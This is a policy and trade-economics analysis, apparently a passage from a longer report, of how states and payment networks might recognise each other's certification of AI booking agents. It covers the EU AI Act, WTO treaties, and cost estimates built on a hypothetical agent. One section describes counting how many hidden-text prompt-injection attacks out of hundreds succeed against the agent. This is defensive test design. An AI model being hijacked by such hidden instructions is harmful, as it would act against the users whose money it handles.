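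Article 39 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*, but the EU does not appear to have concluded any agreement on AI under it by early December 2026. Its older agreements cover physical goods and a few laboratory and manufacturing practices. According to the OECD, the agreement with Japan includes electrical products and telecoms equipment, and the one with New Zealand includes machinery and medical devices. In March 2026 the EU and Switzerland signed an update to their agreement that covers twenty product sectors, but it had not yet entered into force at that point, according to *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026), a notice from the industry association MedTech Europe. Depending on their wording, such agreements may first apply to AI as a component of a medical device or machine they already cover.

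Under an Article 39 agreement, a laboratory in Singapore, for example, could test a face-recognition system for the EU market, much as the Swiss laboratory tests dolls. The agreement would help only where the Act requires an outside certifier. Providers of recruitment software assess it themselves, so there is no outside certificate to recognise. The Act currently requires no assessment of a booking agent such as Wayfare, so even a generous agreement with Singapore would not help one.

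This could change without a new law. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the other seven areas on the list, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. A shortage of European certifiers would be a reason against extending it, but foreign certifiers could help reduce that shortage.

When one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the July amendments generally put the Commission's AI Office in charge of any outside assessment the Act requires. The Commission must have the testing done by notified bodies "designated in accordance with this Regulation". A foreign certifier under Article 39 is authorised to do a notified body's work, but it is unclear whether that counts as being designated as one. An agreement should settle this, since some of the most widely used agents come from companies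 that build their own models.

### What other governments have written about agents

Li (2026) reported on 30 June, in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*, that China had released seven national standards on how agents connect with one another. They cover how agents identify themselves, find one another, collaborate and use outside tools. China issues both mandatory and voluntary national standards, and it is not clear which these are. They deal most directly with identity. The rules on collaboration and tools could also affect an agent's mandate and security, but an agent that can connect to a hotel's booking system may still book the wrong room.

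China also has binding rules. Otsuka and colleagues describe a filing system that creates an official identity record for each registered AI service open to the public, and a requirement to label AI-generated content so others can trace it to the system that produced it. For Wayfare's operator, the filing would probably matter more than the seven standards because it is closer to an admission decision.

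The United States has no federal law on AI identity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works on the subject, but it writes technical standards and guidance and does not license companies. In February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity that covers authenticating agents, authorising what they do, keeping records that nobody can later deny, controlling prompt injection, and governance. These topics address identity, mandate and part of security. In the same month NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative to turn them into standards that different companies' systems can share. As of April, Otsuka and colleagues found no guidance in the concept paper on how to put it into practice, so operators could not yet be assessed against it.

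Singapore's guidance is further along. In October 2025, its cyber security agency published an addendum on agents that names identity spoofing as a threat. The agency tells organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents, to check agents' credentials with short-lived tokens, and to stop one agent from passing its privileges to another without explicit authorisation. If Wayfare used a second agent to find restaurants, for example, that agent should not inherit the power to spend Ana's €900. In January 2026, the country's media and communications regulator added a framework on accountability, transparency, human oversight and data governance. A certifier could more easily build tests from the addendum than from the framework's broad principles.

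Estonia may go further and give agents their own identities, but it does not appear to have published a scheme to compare with the others.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technology, launched a focus group on trustworthy agents on 9 July 2026. According to *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026), the group is to develop frameworks for agents that others can recognise as agents, that act within limits, and that remain answerable to the people they act for. The ITU uses focus groups to gather experts before starting a formal standard, so any certificate based on the group's work is some way off.

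The table sorts these measures by legal force and by the four claims. "Unclear" means that public information about a measure is not enough to classify it.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Identity | Mandate | Security | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Law, applying from December 2027 | Names a responsible provider | Not for individual purchases | Yes | Yes |
| EU transparency rules | Law, applying since August 2026 | Users learn that they are dealing with an AI | No | No | No |
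| China's seven agent standards | National standards, force unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| China's filing system | Law | Official record of each service | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| NIST's concept paper | Preparation for guidance | Yes | Yes | Prompt injection | Little |
| Singapore's security addendum | Guidance | Registry and credentials | Limits on passing on privileges | Yes | Little |
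| Singapore's agent framework | Guidance | Accountability of organisations | Human oversight | Little | Broad principles |
| ITU focus group | Preparation for a standard | Yes | Acting within limits | Unclear | Unclear |

Like the payment networks, states have done the most work on identity. The only detailed legal requirements on behaviour do not apply to booking agents.

Most states also have little testing to share, even where they have institutions to oversee AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from an international group led by researchers in China and Britain, assessed 24 countries from public information. Most did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation, verification and compliance. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for measures such as restricting what an AI system may do or reporting incidents.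 Public information can miss what governments do privately, but a foreign gatekeeper cannot rely on tests it cannot see.

States can, however, settle who is legally responsible for an agent, which no signature can do. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that present protocols can prove an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. They propose an independent register that ties each agent to a legal person. They are promoting their own design, but one can agree with them about the problem without accepting that solution. If Wayfare books a hotel in the wrong Vienna, the hotel can use Visa's registry to find the company to call, but only the law can make that company pay. Other states could also accept an official record of the responsible company comparatively easily,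 as they already accept extracts from company registers.

### Whether states disagree too much to agree on rules

Otsuka and colleagues doubt that harmonisation will work. They argue that governments disagree about what problem regulating AI identity is meant to solve, so aligning the texts would not remove the conflict. Their main example is that an agent that meets the EU's transparency rules may still break China's rules on labelling AI-generated content.

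In the paper's example, the EU requires a machine-readable mark and a disclosure to users, while China requires machine-readable metadata and a visible label. An operator that adds only the European mark breaks the Chinese rule, but it could add both. That costs money, and common rules could reduce the duplication. The example does not show a true conflict, because neither government forbids what the other requires. Content labels also have little to do with whether a payment network should admit an agent.

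Their survey of five jurisdictions is better evidence. The EU's high-risk rules are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, while China's are meant to make AI output traceable to a registered service. Japan's 2025 law on AI states principles but imposes no obligations, and the United States is working on technical standards. Because these purposes differ, an agent that satisfied one government could fail to address another's main concern.

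But governments can want the same fact for different reasons. One may want to know who operates Wayfare so that a customer can sue, and another so that it can trace what the agent publishes. Both could use the same verified company record. Since the paper appeared in April, China's standards and the ITU's focus group have both taken up the identification of agents. They share only the subject so far, and their rules may diverge, but agreement will probably come first on identification.

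States can recognise each other's assessments even if they fail to harmonise their rules. According to the preamble to the agreement between the EU and Switzerland, as published on EUR-Lex, aligning legislation "will facilitate mutual recognition", which makes alignment helpful but not required. If one laboratory tested Wayfare against two rulebooks, a second set of staff would not have to learn how the agent works, and the operator would not have to open its systems twice.

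Otsuka and colleagues have a stronger case when a government is asked to accept another government's rules in place of its own. A consumer regulator that worries about Wayfare steering people to hotels that pay it commission has no reason to accept a pass under rules that don't cover commissions. Trade law treats a request to accept foreign rules separately from a request to accept a foreign test.

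### What trade law asks of governments

The relevant treaty for goods is the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which has three provisions on recognition. To see how they differ, suppose the treaty covers an agent that a laboratory in Singapore has tested for security. The operator wants to sell in a second country that requires its own security test.

Article 2.7 requires the second country to give "positive consideration" to accepting Singapore's technical regulations as equivalent to its own, even if they differ, provided it is satisfied that they adequately fulfil its own objectives. A government that seriously considers the matter and then refuses has complied. Disagreement about purposes is most damaging here, because the foreign rules must achieve what the importing country wants.

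Article 6.1 covers assessment results and contains the duty, described in the first section, to accept equivalent foreign assessments whenever possible. This duty is firmer, and the two countries need not share any objectives, because the importing country keeps its own rules. The importing government still judges what counts as equivalent. It may first ask for consultations, in particular about the laboratory's competence, and it may accept results only from laboratories that the exporting government has designated.

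Article 6.3 encourages governments to be willing to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks, so that the two countries need not argue over each certificate. A government may insist that such an agreement meet the conditions in Article 6.1 and have the potential to make trade easier for both sides. The treaty does not oblige governments to sign these agreements, but some do, as the EU and the United States did in 1998.

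### Goods, services and private networks

All three provisions apply to products, not services, and it is uncertain which of these an agent is. A speaker with a built-in shopping agent is a product when it crosses a border. Wayfare runs on its operator's computers, and Ana receives bookings from it but no copy of the software, so it looks like a service. Downloaded software lies between the two, and WTO members have never agreed on how to classify it.

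da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, observes that WTO discussions relevant to AI have centred on electronic commerce, and examines what the agreement on technical barriers could contribute. The EU seems to think that it applies to at least some AI. The AI Act follows the model of the EU's product safety laws, and Recital 127 gives the EU's commitments under that agreement as a reason for letting in foreign certifiers. But the preamble to an EU law cannot decide the question for other WTO members, and it was probably written with systems in mind that are more like products than Wayfare is.

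If Wayfare is a service, the relevant treaty is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Under Article VII, a government *may* recognise the licences, certificates, education or experience that a service supplier obtained in another country, either by agreement or on its own initiative. GATS has no equivalent of the duty to accept foreign results whenever possible.

GATS is stricter once a government has granted recognition. If the second country agrees with Singapore to accept its licences for travel agents, it must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate joining that agreement or concluding a comparable one. If it recognises Singapore's licences unilaterally, it must give other members a chance to show that their licences should be recognised too. It may not use recognition to discriminate between countries or as a disguised restriction on trade. The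 goods treaty therefore pushes governments towards recognition, while GATS leaves the choice to them but makes it harder to keep a favourable arrangement exclusive.

The two treaties also suit different certificates. Article VII of GATS concerns the supplier, here Wayfare's operator, so it fits a company licence well. It fits a test report on one version of the software rather badly, because the report describes what the supplier uses, not the supplier's qualifications. The technical barriers agreement suits product tests but offers little to an operator that wants a second country to accept its business licence. An agent that is partly product and partly service could need both, so governments have good reason to write an agreement on agents that names the certificates it covers, without waiting for agents to be classified as products or services.

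Neither treaty directly binds Visa, Mastercard or a private wallet. WTO members are governments and separate customs territories, and only they can bring a case. If a card network refuses to look at a Singaporean test report, Wayfare's operator cannot take the network to the WTO. The operator could ask its government to complain about another government, but the complaint would have to be about something the other government had done wrong.

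Trade rules could apply to private certifiers indirectly in two ways. The technical barriers agreement requires governments to take what reasonable measures they can to make private bodies that run conformity assessments follow its rules on acceptance. That might cover a private laboratory that tests speakers against a published standard, but it is hard to apply to a network deciding whom to let into its own payment system, especially if the agent is a service. GATS covers private bodies when they exercise powers that a government has delegated to them. Visa's registry is a business decision today. If a country made a listing there a legal condition for selling travel through an agent, GATS would apply to how Visa used that power, and the country would be responsible for it.

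## Estimating what duplicate checks cost and what recognition would save

No treaty requires card networks or wallets to accept anyone else's tests, so private gatekeepers will accept them only if they benefit. Governments also need staff to run an agreement. Whether recognition saves more than it costs depends mostly on how much the checks overlap and how many agents go through them.

### The arithmetic of six checks

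Suppose *n* gatekeepers each charge *c* to assess an agent, and a share *s* of each assessment is the same work everywhere. Separate assessments cost the operator *nc*. If the gatekeepers accept one another's results for the common part, the operator pays *sc* for that part once and *(1 − s)c* to each gatekeeper for the rest. The total falls to *sc + n(1 − s)c*, a saving of *(n − 1)sc*.

All the costs in the Wayfare example are assumed. If six gatekeepers each charge $40,000, separate checks cost the operator $240,000. If 60% of the work is common to all six, recognition means the operator pays $24,000 once for the common part and $16,000 six times for the rest. The total is $120,000, half the cost of separate checks. More gatekeepers would raise the percentage saved, but never above 60%, because the other 40% of the work is different for each gatekeeper.

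Mutual recognition has running costs, since somebody has to check the certifiers, keep the list of accepted ones and answer complaints. If this costs $3 million a year, 25 agents have to go through the arrangement each year for it to break even. The table shows how much the break-even number depends on the assumptions.

| Case (all figures assumed) | Gatekeepers | Common share | Assessments a year | Saving per agent a year | Agents needed to break even |
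|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 60% | 1 | $120,000 | 25 |
| Less in common | 6 | 20% | 1 | $40,000 | 75 |
| Only identity in common | 6 | 10% | 1 | $20,000 | 150 |
| Reassessment every quarter | 6 | 60% | 4 | $480,000 | 7 |
| Three networks, only identity in common | 3 | 10% | 1 | $8,000 | 375 |

The last row resembles the modest reading of the plan by Ant, Mastercard and Visa, in which the three share little more than company documents. Three companies could probably do that for much less than $3 million, but each operator would still save little.

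Frequent reassessment makes the estimated savings from recognition much larger, as long as the gatekeepers share the checks that are repeated. Suppose they share only identity checks. When the operator replaces Wayfare's model, the operator's directors and bank account stay the same, so nobody needs to repeat the identity check. Each gatekeeper still repeats its own security and behaviour tests, so recognition saves nothing on the update.

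The common share also tends to fall as the group grows. Wayfare's two card networks, wallet and marketplace might have 60% of their work in common, while the two states, which issue ordinary travel licences, overlap with them only in checking company documents. An arrangement among the four private gatekeepers would then save $72,000 per agent. An arrangement among all six, limited to the 10% of work they all have in common, would save $20,000. A small group for behaviour tests and a large one for identity may be better than a single arrangement for everything.

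The formula leaves out two costs. One is reading somebody else's report. If each of the five accepting gatekeepers spends $4,000 on this, the saving in the starting case drops to $100,000. If identity is the only check they have in common, each gatekeeper avoids $4,000 of work but spends $4,000 on reading, so there is no saving.

The other is that a second test sometimes catches what the first one missed. Suppose that one agent in twenty has a serious flaw and that a test catches it 80% of the time. With a single shared test, 1% of agents get through with a flaw. If a flaw does $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $10,000 per agent, much less than the $120,000 saved. If it does $20 million of damage, the expected loss is $200,000 and the duplicate tests are worth having. This calculation somewhat overstates their value, because six similar tests would tend to miss the same flaws. Still,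 a gatekeeper that insists on its own test isn't necessarily being obstructive.

Without a fee, the gatekeepers would pay for an arrangement that saves operators money. In the starting case, the operator saves $120,000 and the gatekeepers pay the $3 million. If 100 agents a year use the arrangement, a fee of $30,000 per agent would cover its costs and still leave every operator $90,000 better off.

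### How much recognition has increased trade

There are few direct measurements of what manufacturers spend on duplicate tests. In the OECD working paper *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) attribute the weak evidence on savings to this lack of data. Economists have mostly studied whether countries trade more after they recognise each other's tests. They usually use a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them, and then check whether countries with an agreement in force trade more than the model predicts.

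*Your assessment is welcome here* (Blyde, 2023) found that Mexico's recognition arrangement with the United States and Canada for electronics raised exports of the products it covers by around 23%. Recognition ought to help a lot in electronics, because parts and finished goods cross borders several times and each delay holds up the next step.

Estimates across many countries vary more. Chen and Mattoo (2004), in *Regionalism in Standards*, studied trade in manufactured goods among 42 countries from 1986 to 2001. They recorded which industries each agreement affected and from what year, and they controlled for anything that changed an industry's exports or imports as a whole. In their main estimate, recognition agreements open to goods from anywhere raised trade between the members by about 89%. When they allowed for the possibility that some pairs of countries were growing closer for other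 reasons, the figure dropped to about 38%. These results are good evidence of a benefit, but the gap between them leaves its size uncertain. The data also record only whether an agreement existed, not whether anybody used it, and parts of the EU–US agreement never worked.

The OECD's *Trade and economic effects of IRC* (2019), a study of international regulatory co-operation (IRC), gives a lower figure. It uses trade data from 1995 to 2013 to compare trade agreements that contain different kinds of promises, and corrects for countries' tendency to sign such agreements with partners they already trade with heavily. A promise by countries to recognise each other's test results was associated with about 12.75% more trade. In a version of the analysis that allows for delayed effects, the total was about 5%.

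Even these figures may overstate the effect of recognition. The OECD warns that agreements with strong provisions on technical barriers tend to have strong provisions on other subjects too, so some of the extra trade may come from those. The effect also differed greatly between sectors: it was about 53% for food and farm products, 13% for manufactured goods, and too small to distinguish from zero for machinery and electrical equipment. That last result is hard to reconcile with Blyde's 23%, although one well-used arrangement can easily have a larger effect than the average commitment in a trade agreement.

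Some of the variation has known causes. Jang (2018), in *How do mutual recognition agreements influence trade?*, reasons that recognition should help most where technical barriers had restricted trade most. Using data on 34 countries and 22 manufacturing sectors from 1995 to 2009, he found that the effect depends on the type of agreement, the time since it took effect, and the technology and competitiveness of the countries and industries involved. An early study of the EU's agreement with Australia found no effect, but Correia de Brito and colleagues point out that the agreement was then only two or three years old, which probably explains the result. An arrangement for agents could likewise appear to fail in its first years, while operators are still learning that it exists.

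### Recognising tests or adopting the same rules

Gatekeepers with limited time need to know whether shared tests or shared rules do more for trade, so they can choose which to work on first. The OECD found a clear effect only for recognising tests. Trade agreements that promised to harmonise rules, or to accept each other's rules as equivalent, had no statistically significant effect once the economists corrected for existing trade. The OECD attributes this to the higher cost of carrying out these promises, which makes governments less likely to keep them.

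The EU did carry out its harmonisation, and Chen and Mattoo estimate that each directive harmonising an industry's rules raised trade between members in that industry by 32%. Together, the two studies suggest that harmonisation raises trade when countries carry it out, but that promises to harmonise often produce little.

A third study, *Harmonization and mutual recognition* (Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha, 2012), compares the two approaches directly using trade agreements among more than 100 countries, but it is a preliminary draft. According to its abstract, mutual recognition has the larger effect. Correia de Brito and colleagues, summarising the same research, report that harmonisation has the larger effect for product rules and recognition has the larger effect for tests. The draft contains some support for both descriptions. Recognition has the larger effect overall because recognising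 tests has such a strong effect, while for product rules alone the text reports a larger effect from harmonisation.

The draft's estimates support this for tests, but they don't settle whether harmonisation or recognition is better for product rules. Recognising tests does much better than harmonising test procedures in every comparison. For product rules, the estimates for the two approaches are too close to tell apart when the calculation includes all the measures at once. In the industries most sensitive to technical barriers, harmonising product rules appears to reduce trade, although the text describes the draft's earlier finding as confirmed there.

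### Who gains and who loses

Recognition can hurt those outside the group. Some agreements have a rule of origin, which limits recognition to goods made in the member countries. Under such a rule, a Korean firm whose product passes a test in Australia would need another test to sell in Europe, while its Australian competitor would not. Chen and Mattoo found that agreements with such rules cut imports from excluded countries by 38% in the industries affected. The cut was 39% for excluded developing countries and 28% for excluded rich ones. Agreements without a rule of origin raised imports from outsiders as well as trade between members. *Regionalism in standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2008) reaches the same conclusion about rules of origin.

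Harmonisation has a different problem, which is that it can disadvantage exporters in developing countries. In the 2004 paper, each EU directive raised imports from rich countries outside the group by 34% and cut imports from developing countries by 16%. Chen and Mattoo suggest that European rules usually ended up nearly as strict as the strictest member's. Firms in rich countries could spread the cost of redesigning a product over customers across the continent, while firms in poorer countries found the stricter rules more expensive to meet and gained less from the larger market.

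An arrangement for agents could have either effect. If networks recognised tests only for agents whose operators are based in certain countries, or for agents first registered with a founding member, they would be adding a rule of origin. An equally good agent from elsewhere would still face all six checks, while its competitors would face fewer. If the networks harmonised by adopting the most demanding member's requirements, large operators could absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

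Even without any such rule, assessments burden small operators more, because an assessment costs about the same whether an agent makes a hundred bookings or a million. Cernat (2022), in *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?*, notes that the average small or medium-sized EU exporter sold less than €1 million abroad in 2020, and the average large one more than €25 million. Wayfare's assumed bill of $240,000 would be 24% of revenue for an operator with revenue of $1 million and about 1% for one with $25 million. Recognition would halve both bills, but only the small operator's decision to enter the market is likely to depend on that saving.

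There is some evidence that recognition brings in new firms. A 2007 study by Baller, described by Correia de Brito and colleagues, found that recognition agreements made firms more likely to start exporting. In telecoms, existing exporters saw little or no benefit. The established operators who could most easily negotiate a recognition agreement for agents may therefore gain the least from it.

The European Commission surveyed EU companies about recognition agreements in 2022 and received just over 200 replies, more than half from small and medium-sized firms. According to Cernat, about a third of respondents used at least one of the EU's agreements. Of those, 80% gave cost savings as a reason, and 73% wanted new or wider agreements. The sample is small, and companies that care about certification were probably the most likely to answer. Cernat also reports gains of 15–40% in export value,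 but he compiled that range from three earlier studies, including Chen and Mattoo's, so it isn't separate evidence.

### The cost of tests and the cost of different rules

Recognition could raise exports by 13% with a much smaller saving in trade costs. If exports rise by 5% for every 1% fall in the cost of trading, an assumed but fairly ordinary response in trade economics, a saving of 2.5% is enough. Blyde's 23% rise would need a saving of a little over 4%. Chen and Mattoo's 89% would need about 13%, and it is hard to believe that tests alone account for that much.

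Correia de Brito and colleagues expect small savings from mutual recognition. They cite estimates that regulatory barriers add an average of 21.5% to the cost of American goods sold in the EU and 25.4% to the cost of European goods sold in the United States. They judge that duplicate tests and certificates account for no more than a few percentage points of this. Most of the rest comes from differences in the rules themselves, which force manufacturers to design and make different products.

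Suppose two countries require different plugs on a kettle. If each accepts test results from the other's laboratories, the manufacturer can have both versions tested in one place. It still has to make two versions, keep both in stock and avoid sending the wrong one. A common plug would remove those three tasks and one of the tests.

Telecoms equipment is the clearest example of the limits of recognition. The EU and the United States have a recognition agreement for it that works well, yet the estimated cost of regulatory barriers was 19.1% in one direction and 22.9% in the other. In electronic goods, where the corresponding part of the agreement failed, the estimate was only 6.5% both ways. Costs are higher in telecoms because the two sides' rules differ more, and a shared test doesn't remove those differences.

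The "few percentage points" is a judgement by experienced researchers, since nobody had measured the cost of duplicate tests separately. The estimates also leave out the sales a company loses while it waits for approval, which can be large. Surveyed exporters do regard procedure as a serious problem. In an earlier survey that Cernat describes, more than 8,000 EU exporters reported over 2,300 problems with certifying their products abroad. More than 90% of these problems arose at least partly from the procedure, not only from the difficulty of meeting the technical standard. But the survey counted complaints, which don't show how much each problem cost.

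### What this implies for agents

Wayfare's operator also has to connect its agent to each gatekeeper's system separately. Suppose that each of the six integrations costs $100,000. Together with the separate assessments, they bring the operator's starting costs to $840,000. Recognising the common part of the assessments would save $120,000 of that, or 14%. If a common message format let the operator reuse half of its first integration at the other five gatekeepers, it would save $250,000. On these assumed figures, the work on formats at FIDO and EMVCo would save about twice as much as sharing tests.

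The balance between integration and assessment costs could shift after the first year. A manufacturer that sells two kinds of kettle pays for the difference on every kettle it makes, whereas an operator can write the code for each network once and copy it for free, apart from maintenance. Assessment costs may recur more often for agents, because a kettle design can stay the same for years but an operator may replace its agent's model several times a year. Six full assessments every quarter would cost $960,000 a year, well over the original cost of all six integrations. Duplicate tests could therefore be a larger share of the total for agents than for goods, provided that gatekeepers insist on testing every new version.

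Some of the savings exporters hope for have no equivalent for AI agents. A Lithuanian exporter of metal products said in the earlier EU survey that certification procedures abroad could cost up to 33% of a product's value. Exporters in that position often have to ship samples to a foreign laboratory and hire a local representative to deal with it. The operator of an AI agent can give a certifier in another country access to a test account in minutes.

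Delay affects both the cost of duplicate checks and the savings from recognition. If a sixth of the 50,000 monthly bookings assumed earlier depend on one gatekeeper, and the operator earns $5 on each, a month's wait for that gatekeeper's approval costs about $42,000 in lost income, slightly more than the assessment itself. Recognition shortens the wait only if the gatekeeper acts on the report when it arrives. If a network accepts the report but then puts the application at the back of a three-month queue, the operator saves a fee but very little time.

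All these figures for agents are illustrations, because the trade studies cover goods and it is unclear whether anyone has measured what operators pay for certification or integration. There is better evidence that the rules are confusing. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points to collections of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 AI-related standards, and describes companies that don't know which of these to follow or which firms to hire to check their compliance. This uncertainty also burdens operators, and mutual recognition would relieve it only if they could easily find out which certificates count.

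The gatekeepers could replace the most important assumptions with data fairly easily. Visa, Mastercard and Ant each know what they ask of an operator and how many staff hours they spend on the answers. They could compare their questionnaires and test plans line by line to learn how much of the work overlaps. Twenty operators could supply their fees, engineering hours and waiting times for each gatekeeper. If 10% of the work overlapped, the networks would do better to begin with a single file of company documents and a common message format. If 60% overlapped and new versions had to be tested every quarter, shared testing could pay for itself with only a handful of agents.

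## Choosing a form of recognition

Gatekeepers that find a large overlap between their checks still have to decide how far to rely on one another. Their options range from reading each other's test reports to admitting any agent that satisfies another gatekeeper's rules. The more they rely on one another, the less work the operator has to repeat and the more control each gatekeeper gives up.

Suppose that Wayfare's card network and wallet both test whether hidden text on a web page can hijack the agent. Assume that the network tries 200 attacks and passes an agent if no more than two succeed, while the wallet tries 500 and passes an agent only if none succeed. Wayfare resists all but one of the network's attacks, so the network admits it. Whether the wallet also admits Wayfare depends on the form of recognition.

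### Sharing reports and naming certifiers

The least demanding form is to share test reports. The network sends the wallet its report, which lists the attacks the network tried, the one that worked and the version of Wayfare tested. The wallet won't admit Wayfare yet, because its own rule allows no successful attacks. But the operator can fix the weakness before paying for the wallet's test, and the wallet can concentrate on attacks the network did not try. The wallet gives up nothing by this arrangement, but the network loses some secrecy, since the report reveals test methods that would interest rivals and attackers.

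Makers of electrical goods have long shared reports in this way. Under the IEC's CB scheme, a kettle maker can take a report from one participating laboratory to certifiers in other countries, who base their own certificates on it after checking local differences such as the plug. Correia de Brito and colleagues describe voluntary arrangements among Asia-Pacific economies for telecoms and electrical equipment, which members can join in stages. In telecoms, the first stage covers test reports and the second covers approvals. Payment companies could adopt a similar staged approach, since a wallet provider that has read many of a network's reports can better judge whether to rely on later ones.

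A gatekeeper can go further, without anyone else's agreement, by naming outside certifiers whose certificates it will accept. Japan's economy ministry, for example, registers both foreign and Japanese certifiers to certify that electrical appliances meet Japan's rules. Hong Kong's regulator of electrical products also recognises certifiers based abroad. Neither government needs a treaty for this or asks for anything in return.

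In the example, the wallet would put the network's laboratory on its list, and the laboratory would run the wallet's 500 attacks for it. The wallet would keep its rule and could remove the laboratory from the list at any time. The possibility of removal might worry an operator that had planned a launch around the laboratory's certificate. The wallet would also have to vet the laboratory itself, because nobody else would have promised to supervise the laboratory for it.

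Unilateral recognition can extend to rules as well as certifiers. When Great Britain accepts the CE mark on a toy, it accepts the EU's requirements for toys along with the EU's assessments.

### The ordinary agreement

The agreement that lets a Swiss laboratory test dolls for the EU is an ordinary mutual recognition agreement, in which a certifier on one side tests products against the rules of the side that will receive them. Under such an agreement, the network's laboratory would run the wallet's 500 attacks on Wayfare and apply the wallet's rule, failing Wayfare if even one attack succeeded, whatever it had scored under the network's rule.

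Under this form, the importing country recognises only that certain foreign certifiers are technically competent and know its requirements. It does not promise to accept products that are good enough for the other side. Correia de Brito and colleagues say that the importing country keeps its objectives on safety, health, the environment and consumer protection unchanged, and that it does not have to change its assessment procedures.

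The importer gives up some control over who does the testing, because the other side's authorities choose and supervise the certifiers. It has to trust those authorities as well as the laboratory. In return, its own exporters get the same treatment. The operator can have both tests done in one place, by people who already know how Wayfare works, but it still has to satisfy two sets of rules.

This is by far the most common kind of agreement between governments. Correia de Brito and colleagues count more than 130 recognition agreements, most of them between two governments that keep their differing rules. The agreements most often cover telecoms equipment, electronics and the manufacture of medicines. Few reports describe how the agreements work in practice, so the number of agreements is poor evidence of how many certificates are accepted. Only two of the six product sectors in the 1998 EU–US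 agreement were operating when their paper appeared.

The agreements also take a lot of staff time. Officials have to win support from ministers, legislators and businesses before the talks, and specialists have to maintain the agreement afterwards. That time is easier to justify for telecoms equipment, where many countries have made such agreements before, than it would be for the first agreement on agents.

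### Aligning the rules first

If the two sides adopt the same rule before they recognise each other's certificates, one test is enough. Correia de Brito and colleagues call this an enhanced agreement and give the EU–US agreement on marine equipment, signed in 2004, as an example. It covers equipment such as fire doors, life-saving gear and navigation instruments, for which governments had already agreed international requirements through the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. The EU and the United States listed the products for which they considered their rules equivalent. For those products, the US accepts the EU's approval and the EU accepts the US Coast Guard's.

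The network and the wallet could likewise agree on a single test of 500 attacks, of which at most one may succeed. Wayfare would take the test once, and both would accept the certificate. The wallet, which used to allow no successful attacks, would have to allow one, and the network would have to pay for 300 more attacks. Neither could change the rule alone without putting the recognition at risk.

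This last concession matters more for agents than for fire doors. If criminals invent a new kind of hidden instruction, the wallet provider will want to add it to the test that week. An agreement could let either side add attacks to its test in an emergency and give the other a few months to adopt or reject them.

Alignment can be one-sided. The EU has agreements of this type for countries that hope to join it and for some of its neighbours. These countries first bring their rules into line with the EU's, while the EU gives up very little. A small wallet provider that wanted Visa to accept its test results would probably have to align its rules with Visa's in the same way.

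### Accepting the other side's rules

The most demanding form of recognition is to admit a product because it meets the other side's rules, even though they differ from one's own. The wallet would admit Wayfare because the network passed it, despite the successful attack.

The EU reached this form through a court case about blackcurrant liqueur. Cassis de Dijon contains 15–20% alcohol, but German law required at least 25% in a fruit liqueur. Germany refused a German retailer permission to sell the French drink, and defended the rule partly by arguing that weak spirits would get people used to alcohol. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that a drink lawfully made and sold in one member state should in principle have access to the others. Buyers could check its strength on the label. A country may still keep a product out for a sufficiently good reason, such as public health or consumer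 protection.

If the same reasoning applied to agents, a consumer regulator that objected to Wayfare's commissions might have to accept a notice on the booking page, even though it would prefer a separate approval.

Australia and New Zealand have a similar system, the Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Arrangement, which began in 1998. A business that can lawfully sell a product in one country can generally sell it in the other without meeting that country's product standards. The arrangement also covers many occupations, so a nurse registered in one country can register in the other. Each country keeps its own rules on how products are sold, such as age limits. Either country can also suspend recognition of a product for up to a year if it sees a danger to health, safety or the environment, while ministers decide what to do. A similar clause would suit agents well, because the wallet could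 block Wayfare after a serious incident without ending the whole agreement.

Correia de Brito and colleagues found no other examples of governments mutually recognising each other's rules for goods. Both cases depend on unusually deep economic integration and on shared institutions at a high political level. Both also use harmonised rules for some of the subjects where governments are least willing to accept differences. In the EU, the European Commission oversees the system and a court enforces it.

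Visa, Mastercard and Ant have no equivalent of that court. If the wallet thought the network's rule too lax, it could complain or leave. The wallet would be unwise to promise to accept whatever rules the network writes in future.

### How accreditation makes a certificate acceptable abroad

Whichever form of recognition they choose, gatekeepers need grounds for trusting certifiers they have never dealt with. Accreditors have built a network to provide those grounds, mainly through peer evaluation. Accreditors from several countries examine another country's accreditor, and if it passes, the network's other members agree to treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own.

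The European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) organises this in Europe and some neighbouring countries. By June 2026, 44 accreditors had signed its agreement, and it had scheduled 21 peer evaluations for the year (EA, 2026). Accreditors join for particular fields. In the first half of the year, EA confirmed Iceland's accreditor for inspection and the Dutch one for ten fields, from calibration to the certification of people. It also carried out an extraordinary evaluation in Montenegro, outside the normal cycle. The Asia-Pacific equivalent, the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC), had a pool of 222 evaluators and technical experts in September 2025 (APAC, 2026).

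A world body in turn evaluates the regional ones. Until the end of 2025, ILAC did this for laboratories and inspection, and IAF did it for certifiers. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both. It has members from 142 countries and a single recognition arrangement in place of the previous two, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* (2026), an announcement by UKAS, Britain's national accreditor.

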